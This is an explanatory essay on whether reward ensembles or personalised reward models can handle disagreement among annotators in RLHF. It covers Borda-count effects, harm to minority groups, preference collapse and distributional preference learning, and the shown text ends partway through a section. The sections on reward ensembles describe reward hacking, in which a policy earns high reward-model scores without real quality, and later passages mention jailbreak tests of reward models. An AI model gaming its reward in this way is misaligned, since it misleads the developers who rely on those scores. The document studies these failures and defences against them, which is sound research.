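# Can reward ensembles or personalised reward models avoid the problem of representing a diverse population with one reward?

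## What does it mean to give a diverse population one reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their output. People compare responses and say which is better. Developers then fit a function, the reward model, that gives any response a numerical score, and train the language model to produce responses that score well. The people comparing responses often disagree, but the usual reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who will read it. Researchers have proposed using several reward models, fitting separate ones to groups, making the user an input to the model, or dropping the score altogether. How much each approach helps depends on what goes wrong when many people share one reward.

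RLHF is one part of post-training, the training developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, where the model imitates examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Training on preferences covers much of what no program can check, such as tone, style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Two people can have different preferences about these qualities without either being mistaken.

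### RLHF in three steps

Lambert illustrates style with the example of a user who writes that they are panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and tells the user to rest.

Developers first collect judgements. They sample responses from a model that can already follow instructions and ask annotators which they prefer. Say ten annotators see the two replies, and seven choose the warm one. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward data covered 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons.

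The second step fits the reward model. Developers usually take a language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

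The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 higher, and 88% when it scores 2 higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Some authors multiply the difference by a factor β, the choice sharpness, which measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost never pick the other response. Ordinary reward training leaves β at 1, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every score.

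Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all pairs of a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. With only the ten judgements above to fit, the minimum lies where the predicted probability is 0.7, which puts the warm reply ln(7/3), or about 0.85, ahead of the blunt one. Nothing in the formula records who made which choice.

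In the third step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the score. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, the model treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so this term, weighted by λ, penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model. Lambert explains the penalty as a guard against over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in a reward that is only a proxy for what people want. Lambert writes β for the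 weight, while Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write β for its inverse.

The weight λ affects how often the minority gets the reply it prefers. If the policy can take any form, the best one is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. At λ = 1, the trained model gives the warm reply 70% of the time, which matches the split among annotators. With the same reward, it gives the warm reply 97% of the time at λ = 0.25 and more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1, so the three people who wanted bluntness almost never get it.

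### The claim and the evidence for it

The standard statement of the problem comes from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023): "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." The paper classes this as a fundamental problem, which would require a method other than RLHF, rather than a tractable one, which better practice could address. It argues that RLHF is usually set up as if there were one human with one reward function, although evaluators differ in preferences, expertise and capability. Current techniques treat those differences as noise, so when preferences conflict the majority wins, possibly at the expense of under-represented groups.

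As evidence that annotators disagree, they cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three early projects, against the 50% expected from random choice. The three projects measured slightly different things. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest figure, 63%, which is the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers they hired. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that labellers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. For InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

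These agreement rates may reflect annotators' mistakes, real differences in preference, or both. If everyone shares one ranking of responses but picks the better of two only 84% of the time, two annotators will agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of pairs. They will also agree on about 73% if nobody makes mistakes but every pair of responses splits the population 84 to 16. Stiennon and colleagues report that taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. That increase could come from errors cancelling out or from outvoting a minority with a settled, different view.

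Better evidence of plain error comes from the summarisation project, where agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. But the pools of annotators were narrow, and a broader pool might well disagree more. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the company had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers decided whom to keep working with. The agreement rates show that conflicting labels are common, but not how much of the conflict is about values.

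Casper and colleagues explain each of their classifications in an appendix. They begin the explanation for this one with the word "Trivial" and call the problem a broader limitation of AI alignment itself rather than of RLHF. This fits poorly with their definition of a fundamental problem, because giving up RLHF would not remove a limitation of alignment itself.

The objection to giving a diverse population one reward can be read as two complaints. The first is that a single score per response discards the information about who wanted what. Better models can keep that information, and Casper and colleagues point to work that models several evaluators, or tunes a model to individuals, as an improvement on majority rule. The second is that groups sometimes want incompatible things from the same system. Modelling their wishes accurately does not make those wishes compatible, and Casper and colleagues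 say that none of the techniques they list solves this. Ouyang and colleagues had already written in 2022 that no one can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

So a developer who replaces one reward with five, or with a million, could completely answer the first complaint without addressing the second. No method satisfies everybody, so a workaround shouldn't be judged by whether it does. Casper and colleagues suggest a comparison with democracies, which also fail to align diverse preferences but tend to be more acceptable than less democratic arrangements. On their view, a method should be judged by whether the way it combines preferences is acceptable. This question belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, which includes impossibility results such as Arrow's theorem.

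### Representing, learning and deciding

A single reward function can represent a diverse population exactly if it takes the user as a third input. If user $u$ has reward $r_u(x,y)$, setting $r(x,y,u) = r_u(x,y)$ reproduces everyone's rewards. This is still one function, but it can rank the warm reply first for one person and the blunt reply first for another. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes formal responses and another who likes casual ones. A shared reward fitted to both gives the two styles nearly equal scores and suits neither user. A personalised reward also takes a sample of the user's own comparisons as input, so it can favour the style that user likes.

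The function need not be enormous, either. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) sets out a compact form:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

The vector $e(x,y)$ is a fixed network's numerical encoding of the prompt and response. The matrix $V$, which all users share, has K columns, each a direction along which one response can score higher than another. The K numbers in $w_u$ are the weights user $u$ gives these directions. If one direction tracked warmth, two users with opposite weights on it would get opposite rankings of the two replies. The model can therefore represent disagreement if each person's preferences fit a numerical score. Casper and colleagues doubt that they do, because what a person wants depends on context and changes over time.

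Learning such a function from data is a separate problem. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had only one labeller because of cost, so for those pairs the data cannot show whether a second person would have chosen differently. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that each evaluator sees a small subset of the possible responses and a small subset of the evaluators sees each response, while the reward has to cover prompts and responses that nobody has judged. Sometimes developers also don't know who gave which judgement or what that person wanted. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses this case and treats it as an open question whether individual rewards can still be inferred.

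Even if developers knew all ten annotators' rewards perfectly, they would still have to decide how to use them. If each annotator is talking to the system alone, it can give each the reply they want, so the presentation example poses no difficulty. Other cases do, because some behaviour has to be the same for everyone and some responses affect people besides the user. Someone must then pick an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose a single reply has to serve all ten. The seven each get a utility of 1 from the warm reply and 0 from the blunt one, while the three each get 0 from the warm reply and 5 from the blunt one. The warm reply wins a headcount, but the blunt reply has the higher average utility, 1.5 to 0.7. Collecting more data about these ten people would not settle which rule to use.

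Ouyang and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a text disproportionately affects a minority group and developers may want to give more weight to labellers from that group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats what it means to align a system to "the people" as a normative question. Developers who use ordinary RLHF adopt one answer by default, because under idealised conditions a fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule.

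Dai and Fleisig similarly separate the last two problems, dividing preference modelling into generalising preferences to new outputs and deciding how to aggregate them. They observe that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with the first. The two problems can still interact. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that when a population contains several types of user, the best single policy under certain conditions is the one that maximises average reward across the types, but finding it may require knowing which annotator gave which label. A developer who has decided to use averaging may therefore be unable to do so without that information.

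The proposed routes take on different parts of this:

- **Reward ensembles** are several reward models used together. If their spread only measures the system's uncertainty, they address none of the three problems. If they stand for different people, they address representing and, with suitable training, learning: Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a set of rewards in which the share favouring a response matches the share of annotators who favoured it.
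- **Group rewards**, one for each cluster of annotators, represent disagreement between groups and ease learning by pooling the data within each, but someone still has to decide how much each group counts.
- **Personalised reward models** represent disagreement down to the individual and tackle learning by sharing structure across users, and they put off deciding for as long as each user can have a separate answer.
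- **Methods without a scalar reward**, such as Nash learning from human feedback, train a policy to hold up as well as possible in pairwise comparison against any rival policy, which mainly addresses deciding, because it replaces the aggregation rule, and does not by itself identify who wants what.

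## What does a single reward do when people disagree?

Fitting one reward to conflicting comparisons amounts to holding a vote, which under idealised conditions uses the Borda count.

### How fitting a reward counts votes

Take a single prompt. Let μ be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that annotators compare, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $z$. The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

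$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry reward $r^*$ fitted in RLHF ranks responses in this order, so $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$ if and only if $B(y) > B(y')$. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

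The proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, a small change in the score of $y$ makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to that score is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big] = 0$$

The first term is the win rate the model predicts for $y$ against $z$, and the second is the real one. Averaged over alternatives they must be equal, so

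$$B(y) = f\big(r^*(y)\big), \qquad f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(t - r^*(z))\big]$$

Every term in $f$ increases with $t$, so $f$ is strictly increasing and the response with the higher Borda score has the higher reward. The fitted model matches each response's overall win rate, but it can be wrong about comparisons between particular pairs.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these comparisons is about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. It therefore predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, although only two of the five prefer red to blue.

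### Does the majority win?

The common summary that the majority wins, which Casper and colleagues use, is correct for two responses, because there is only one contest, but can be wrong for three or more. Three of the five people above put blue first, yet the reward model scores red higher, which nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options, so it tends to pick a compromise and mark down responses that split opinion. Critics say it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that some of the "safe average" feel of chatbots may come from this property of the loss as well as from deliberate safety training, though this is a prediction from the theory and not a measurement.

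The result is much closer to majority rule if developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do. Every $P(y \succ z)$ then becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of its rivals that it defeats. Ranking candidates by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none. In the earlier example of the nervous presenter, the majority vote turns a seven-to-three split into ten-to-zero before training starts.

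Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a reward fitted after majority voting always gives the top score to a response that beats every other by majority, if there is one. They show that ordinary RLHF does the same when each pair has only one label, which is the usual situation, and suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice. This gives little reassurance to voters who prefer blue, because the majority in the proof is a majority of the recorded labels. With one label per pair, that is one person's opinion, and there is a 40% chance that the person asked about red and blue prefers red. Real reward models also generalise across many similar pairs, each labelled by a different person, which pools the labels again and probably brings the behaviour back towards Borda.

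### The summary nobody strongly wants

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which compromise looks less attractive. Three equally common types of user want a text summarised. Type A strongly prefers a long summary, type B strongly prefers a short one, and type C slightly prefers medium length. Annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and each length is equally likely to be the alternative. The first three rows give the rewards, and the last two follow from them.

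| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Types A and C each choose it over the short summary 73% of the time and type B only 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. It beats the long summary by the same margin. Majority voting wouldn't help, because with enough annotators the medium summary would win both contests outright.

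Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. Shirali and colleagues judge by average reward. Someone who cared most about the worst-off user might prefer the medium summary, which gives everybody 1, while each of the others gives two types 0. They reply that comparisons reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so nobody can tell from the data who is worst off. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. This is a good argument about what comparison data can support, but it doesn't settle what a developer ought to want, and they call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question.

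The averages and the Borda scores disagree because Borda takes little account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues make this precise for annotators who always choose the response they value more. If $F_u(t)$ is the share of alternatives that person $u$ values below $t$, ignoring ties, then

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[F_u(r_u(y))\big]$$

A single reward replaces how much each person values a response with its percentile in that person's ranking. A response that would transform someone's life therefore counts no more than a first choice that is only slightly better than the alternatives. The paper's example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which is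 slightly nicer for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

Ignoring intensity can be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. So disagreement that looks like random noise does little harm. The problems come from systematic disagreement, such as when one identifiable group needs a response that everyone else finds mildly annoying.

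### The choice of alternatives affects the winner

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Green is nobody's first choice, but including it gives red five more votes and blue only three, which puts red ahead by one. Adding a second, nearly identical shade of green would increase red's lead to three votes.

Shirali and colleagues show how little it can take. Two equally common types of user give three responses these rewards:

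| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average and beats response 1 by 50.2% to 49.8%. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57% of comparisons, while response 2 does so in only 52%. So the response with the highest fitted reward depends on how often response 3 is sampled. If developers sample responses 1 and 2 equally often, response 2 gets the highest fitted reward when response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives, but response 1 does when response 3 makes up 4%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the same result more certain. The result also depends on the annotators' reliability. When all three responses are sampled equally, response 1 gets the highest fitted reward, but response 2 does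 if the choice sharpness β is halved.

This is awkward because developers usually don't choose alternatives with any such vote in mind. A language model generates them, and it may produce one answer in a dozen paraphrases and another only once. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction, due to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours. It keeps the fitted reward stable when someone adds a near-duplicate, but the result depends on how somebody chooses to measure similarity between responses.

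Shirali and colleagues looked for these effects in real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers treated the four answers as competing responses and political leanings as user types (48% Democratic, 45% Republican, 7% neither or no answer), then inferred each group's rewards using a standard model of choice. When the four answers are sampled equally, C gets the highest Borda score, although every group ranks it second or third. D has the highest average reward, as it is the Republicans' first choice and the unaffiliated group's second. Shifting 20 percentage points of sampling probability between the answers is enough to change the Borda winner.

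They picked that question as an illustration, so the wider count is more informative. Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, some change in sampling altered the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top answer in 136. For half of the 306, a shift of less than 23 percentage points was enough. Survey answers are also a rough substitute for chatbot responses, because respondents didn't compare one answer with another.

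A test with a language model suggests that training a single reward on everyone's pooled labels can reduce overall accuracy only modestly. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a set of chatbot conversations using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. An ordinary reward model, trained on these labels without knowing who gave them, agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A method that used labels from every type on every pair reached 93.9%, which suggests that some of the ordinary model's errors came from ignoring who gave each label.

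### What happens to small groups

An average can still hide a group that does badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present what they call an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the average reward that group $u$ gets from a policy π, minus the KL penalty. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that maximises it, in other words the model the group would get if developers trained only on its own preferences. The alignment gap is what the group loses by getting the shared model:

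$$\text{Gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa}{64\,\lambda^2 L\,M^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more than two, ε is how much further this group lies from some reference group than any other group does. The constants κ, L and M describe the reward model's features and the policy. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

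The reasoning is that pooled choice probabilities are an average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by size, so a small and unusual group lies far from the average. A reward fitted to the average is then far from the group's own reward, and training on it gives the wrong policy for that group. Two problems in the proof make the exact formula less trustworthy, though neither changes the direction of the effect. The last step squares the distance between the two rewards, but the published bound leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared, and the argument as written supports only the smaller, squared version. The proof also assumes that a single Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which Shirali and colleagues show isn't generally possible for a mixture of groups.

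"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this result, because the theorem compares the shared model with each group's own ideal. Suppose one group values a warm reply 2 points above a blunt one, and another values the blunt reply 2 points above the warm one. With λ = 1 and a starting model equally likely to give either, the first group's ideal policy gives the warm reply 88% of the time and the second's gives it 12% of the time. No single policy can match both, however well the developer knows the two groups' rewards, so the gap is not evidence against using one reward in particular. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this and train a policy for whichever group is worst off.

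In one of their experiments, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive reviews that were too long when trained on the pooled reward. The model trained for the worst-off group wrote reviews that were both short and positive. A single policy could therefore satisfy both groups in this case, but training on the pooled reward did not produce one.

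In another experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. One preferred answers that an elementary-school student could follow, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field would understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

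| Group ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

Accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.420, which is worse than chance. Most of the fall happens by 2:1, when the minority is still a third of the users. The weighted accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would miss the problem. When GPT-4 judged responses to 50 test prompts by the minority's standards, the finished single-reward model's win rate against its starting point also fell, from 52% at 1:1 to 45% at 10:1. These are simulated people with deliberately opposed tastes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real annotators.

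### Overruling a unanimous preference

Borda never ranks a response below one that everybody likes less. Real reward models can, because they compute scores from shared parameters, so changing one response's score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. It proves that with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a wide family of similar losses, the fitted reward can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. This can happen even when each annotator's own ranking fits some reward of this form.

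A four-reply example, adapted from the opening of their proof, shows how. The reward depends on two features, length in hundreds of words and a quality score. Eighty per cent of annotators give a reply 1 point per hundred words and 6 per unit of quality. The other 20% subtract 2 points per hundred words and add 1 per unit of quality. Everyone judges all six pairs of replies and always chooses the one they score higher.

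| Reply | Words | Quality | Score, 80% group | Score, 20% group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 6.00 | 39.00 | 0.00 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 200 | 6.00 | 38.00 | 2.00 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 100 | 5.00 | 31.00 | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 95 | 5.01 | 31.01 | 3.11 | 2.68 |

Everyone prefers reply 4 to reply 3, but the fitted reward ranks reply 3 higher. Replies 1 and 2 differ only in length, and 80% of people choose the longer one. These people hardly care about length, but their votes don't record how strong a preference is, so length gets a weight of 0.67. Quality gets only 0.41, because the 20% who dislike length vote against the better replies, which happen to be longer. Replies 3 and 4 are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the other five comparisons largely determine the weights.

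How often this happens in deployed systems is unclear, because the theorem shows only that bad cases exist, and developers often train the features as well as the last layer. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is rare, but treat the result as a sign that a reward model can miss even the clearest signal in its data. They also report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Taking majority votes first doesn't fix the problem, since Ge and colleagues prove that any such linear rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes overrule a unanimous one. They also construct a rule that respects unanimity by imposing it as a constraint.

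### Preference collapse

A low λ, which nearly eliminated the blunt reply in the presentation example, can also turn small errors in the ranking into large ones. In the summary-length example, the medium summary's fitted reward is only 0.013 above the others. If the starting model produces each length a third of the time, training with λ = 1 raises the medium summary's share to 33.6%, a change no user would notice. The share rises to 64% at λ = 0.01 and almost 100% at λ = 0.001. People's preferences haven't changed, and two thirds of the population would still strongly prefer a different length.

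Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse". Some proposed remedies keep the single reward and limit how strongly the policy optimises it. This preserves more variety, but in the idealised case a higher fitted reward still means that a response's probability is multiplied by a larger factor, at every λ.

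## Does an ensemble of reward models capture disagreement between people?

A single reward model merges conflicting judgements before policy training begins. Training several reward models can help, depending on why they differ. A developer can learn almost nothing about disagreement between people from copies of one model trained on the same pooled data. Reward models built to represent different people capture this disagreement better, although the comparisons do not establish which people they represent.

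### Ensembles that measure uncertainty

An early use of ensembles in RLHF was to choose which comparisons to ask people about, by looking for pairs on which the models disagreed. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports no significant improvement from doing this with human data. Researchers later tried ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without real quality. If several models make different errors, a large gap between their scores is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of a response:

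$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - c\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Mean scoring gives little protection against overestimated rewards, because one model's large overestimate still raises the average. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score, so it avoids an overestimate if at least one member doesn't overestimate. Variance-penalised scoring subtracts a larger penalty when the members disagree more, and the developer chooses the penalty's weight $c$.

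Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward as a random quantity with distribution $p$, which the ensemble approximates, and imagine an adversary who picks a worse distribution $Q$ but pays for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

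When λ is very large, the adversary barely changes the weights, so the result is close to the mean. As λ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is the variance-penalised rule with $c = 1/(2\lambda)$. For simplicity, the paper uses the weight of the KL penalty from policy training as λ, although the two need not be equal, as the paper notes.

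In their illustration, eight of ten models score a suspect response highly and two flag it. Suppose the scores are 2 and −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance 1.44. At λ = 10, the exact formula gives 1.32 and the variance-penalised rule gives 1.33. At λ = 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.60, but the variance-penalised rule gives −1.48, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores. The normal approximation is therefore poor when the members split into opposing groups, as an ensemble of people with opposed tastes would.

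The derivation also leaves open whether to be pessimistic and let uncertainty lower the score. A Bayesian calculation in the same paper gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the score. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking.

Early experiments were encouraging about that aim. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 sampled responses, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members share some errors. For example, assistants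 trained against an ensemble for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats.

In the first experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped some labels at random to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. All disagreement in this set-up is therefore error, which a good method ignores.

### Why copies of a model don't stand for people

Suppose 70% of a large population prefer the warm reply to the nervous presenter and 30% the blunt one. In a bootstrap ensemble, a design that *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) recommends for measuring uncertainty from limited data, each member trains on its own random resample of the pooled labels. With $N$ labels for this pair, each member puts the warm reply about ln(7/3), or 0.85, ahead. The members' estimates of that gap vary with a standard deviation of roughly

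$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N \times 0.7 \times 0.3}}$$

The spread between members falls from 0.22 with 100 labels to 0.02 with 10,000, but the population is still split 70 to 30. Even with 100 labels, nearly every member ranks the warm reply first, so anyone who counted the members' preferences as votes would conclude that people are unanimous. If all members train on exactly the same labels, as Coste and colleagues' did, and each reply has its own free score, the spread is zero.

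Each member of the ensemble records the split in one sense, because a reward gap of 0.85 corresponds to a predicted probability of 70%. But a single reward model records it equally well, so the other members add no information about the split. Like the agreement rates, the gap can't show whether the minority's labels were settled preferences or mistakes.

The models in real ensembles do disagree, and the disagreement comes from training. Eisenstein and colleagues built 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, crossing five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On the two tasks with human preference labels, the standard deviation of accuracy on familiar data was less than one percentage point within each size. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked a different response best out of 16 more than half the time. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*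 (2024) reports that ten models trained under identical conditions typically differed by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 20. Some of that difference is only in where each model's scale starts, but for chat responses much of it remained in the gaps between the scores of accepted and rejected responses. In both studies the models learned from the same judgements, so the variation can't be due to which people were asked.

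To measure disagreement between people, researchers have to collect several people's judgements of the same thing. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses both an ensemble and ratings from several people. It treats the spread among the models as a sign of limited data and the spread among the human ratings as a sign that the objective is ambiguous, and it lowers an action's score for either kind of spread. That may be sensible when the aim is caution, but it penalises any option that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs.

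### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, proposed distributional preference learning to detect disagreement that pooled data would otherwise hide. The model gives each response a range of possible scores. This range represents "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity, careless mistakes or different instructions. Unlike the spread of a bootstrap ensemble, the range can remain even with unlimited data.

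They built two versions. One gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ and treats its score as normally distributed. The other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons without annotator identities. In the normal version, the predicted chance that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

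where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and training maximises the probability of the recorded choices. In a synthetic test, a coin flip that the model couldn't observe determined the value of some options and had no effect on the others. The models correctly gave a wide distribution to the affected options.

The main experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled the two sets without labelling which comparisons came from which. They computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the response itself explains. For the normal-distribution version of the model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data, indicating that something other than the response also affected the combined scores.

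They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a model scores the harmful answer above a safe one. "Cautious" means the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of its mean.

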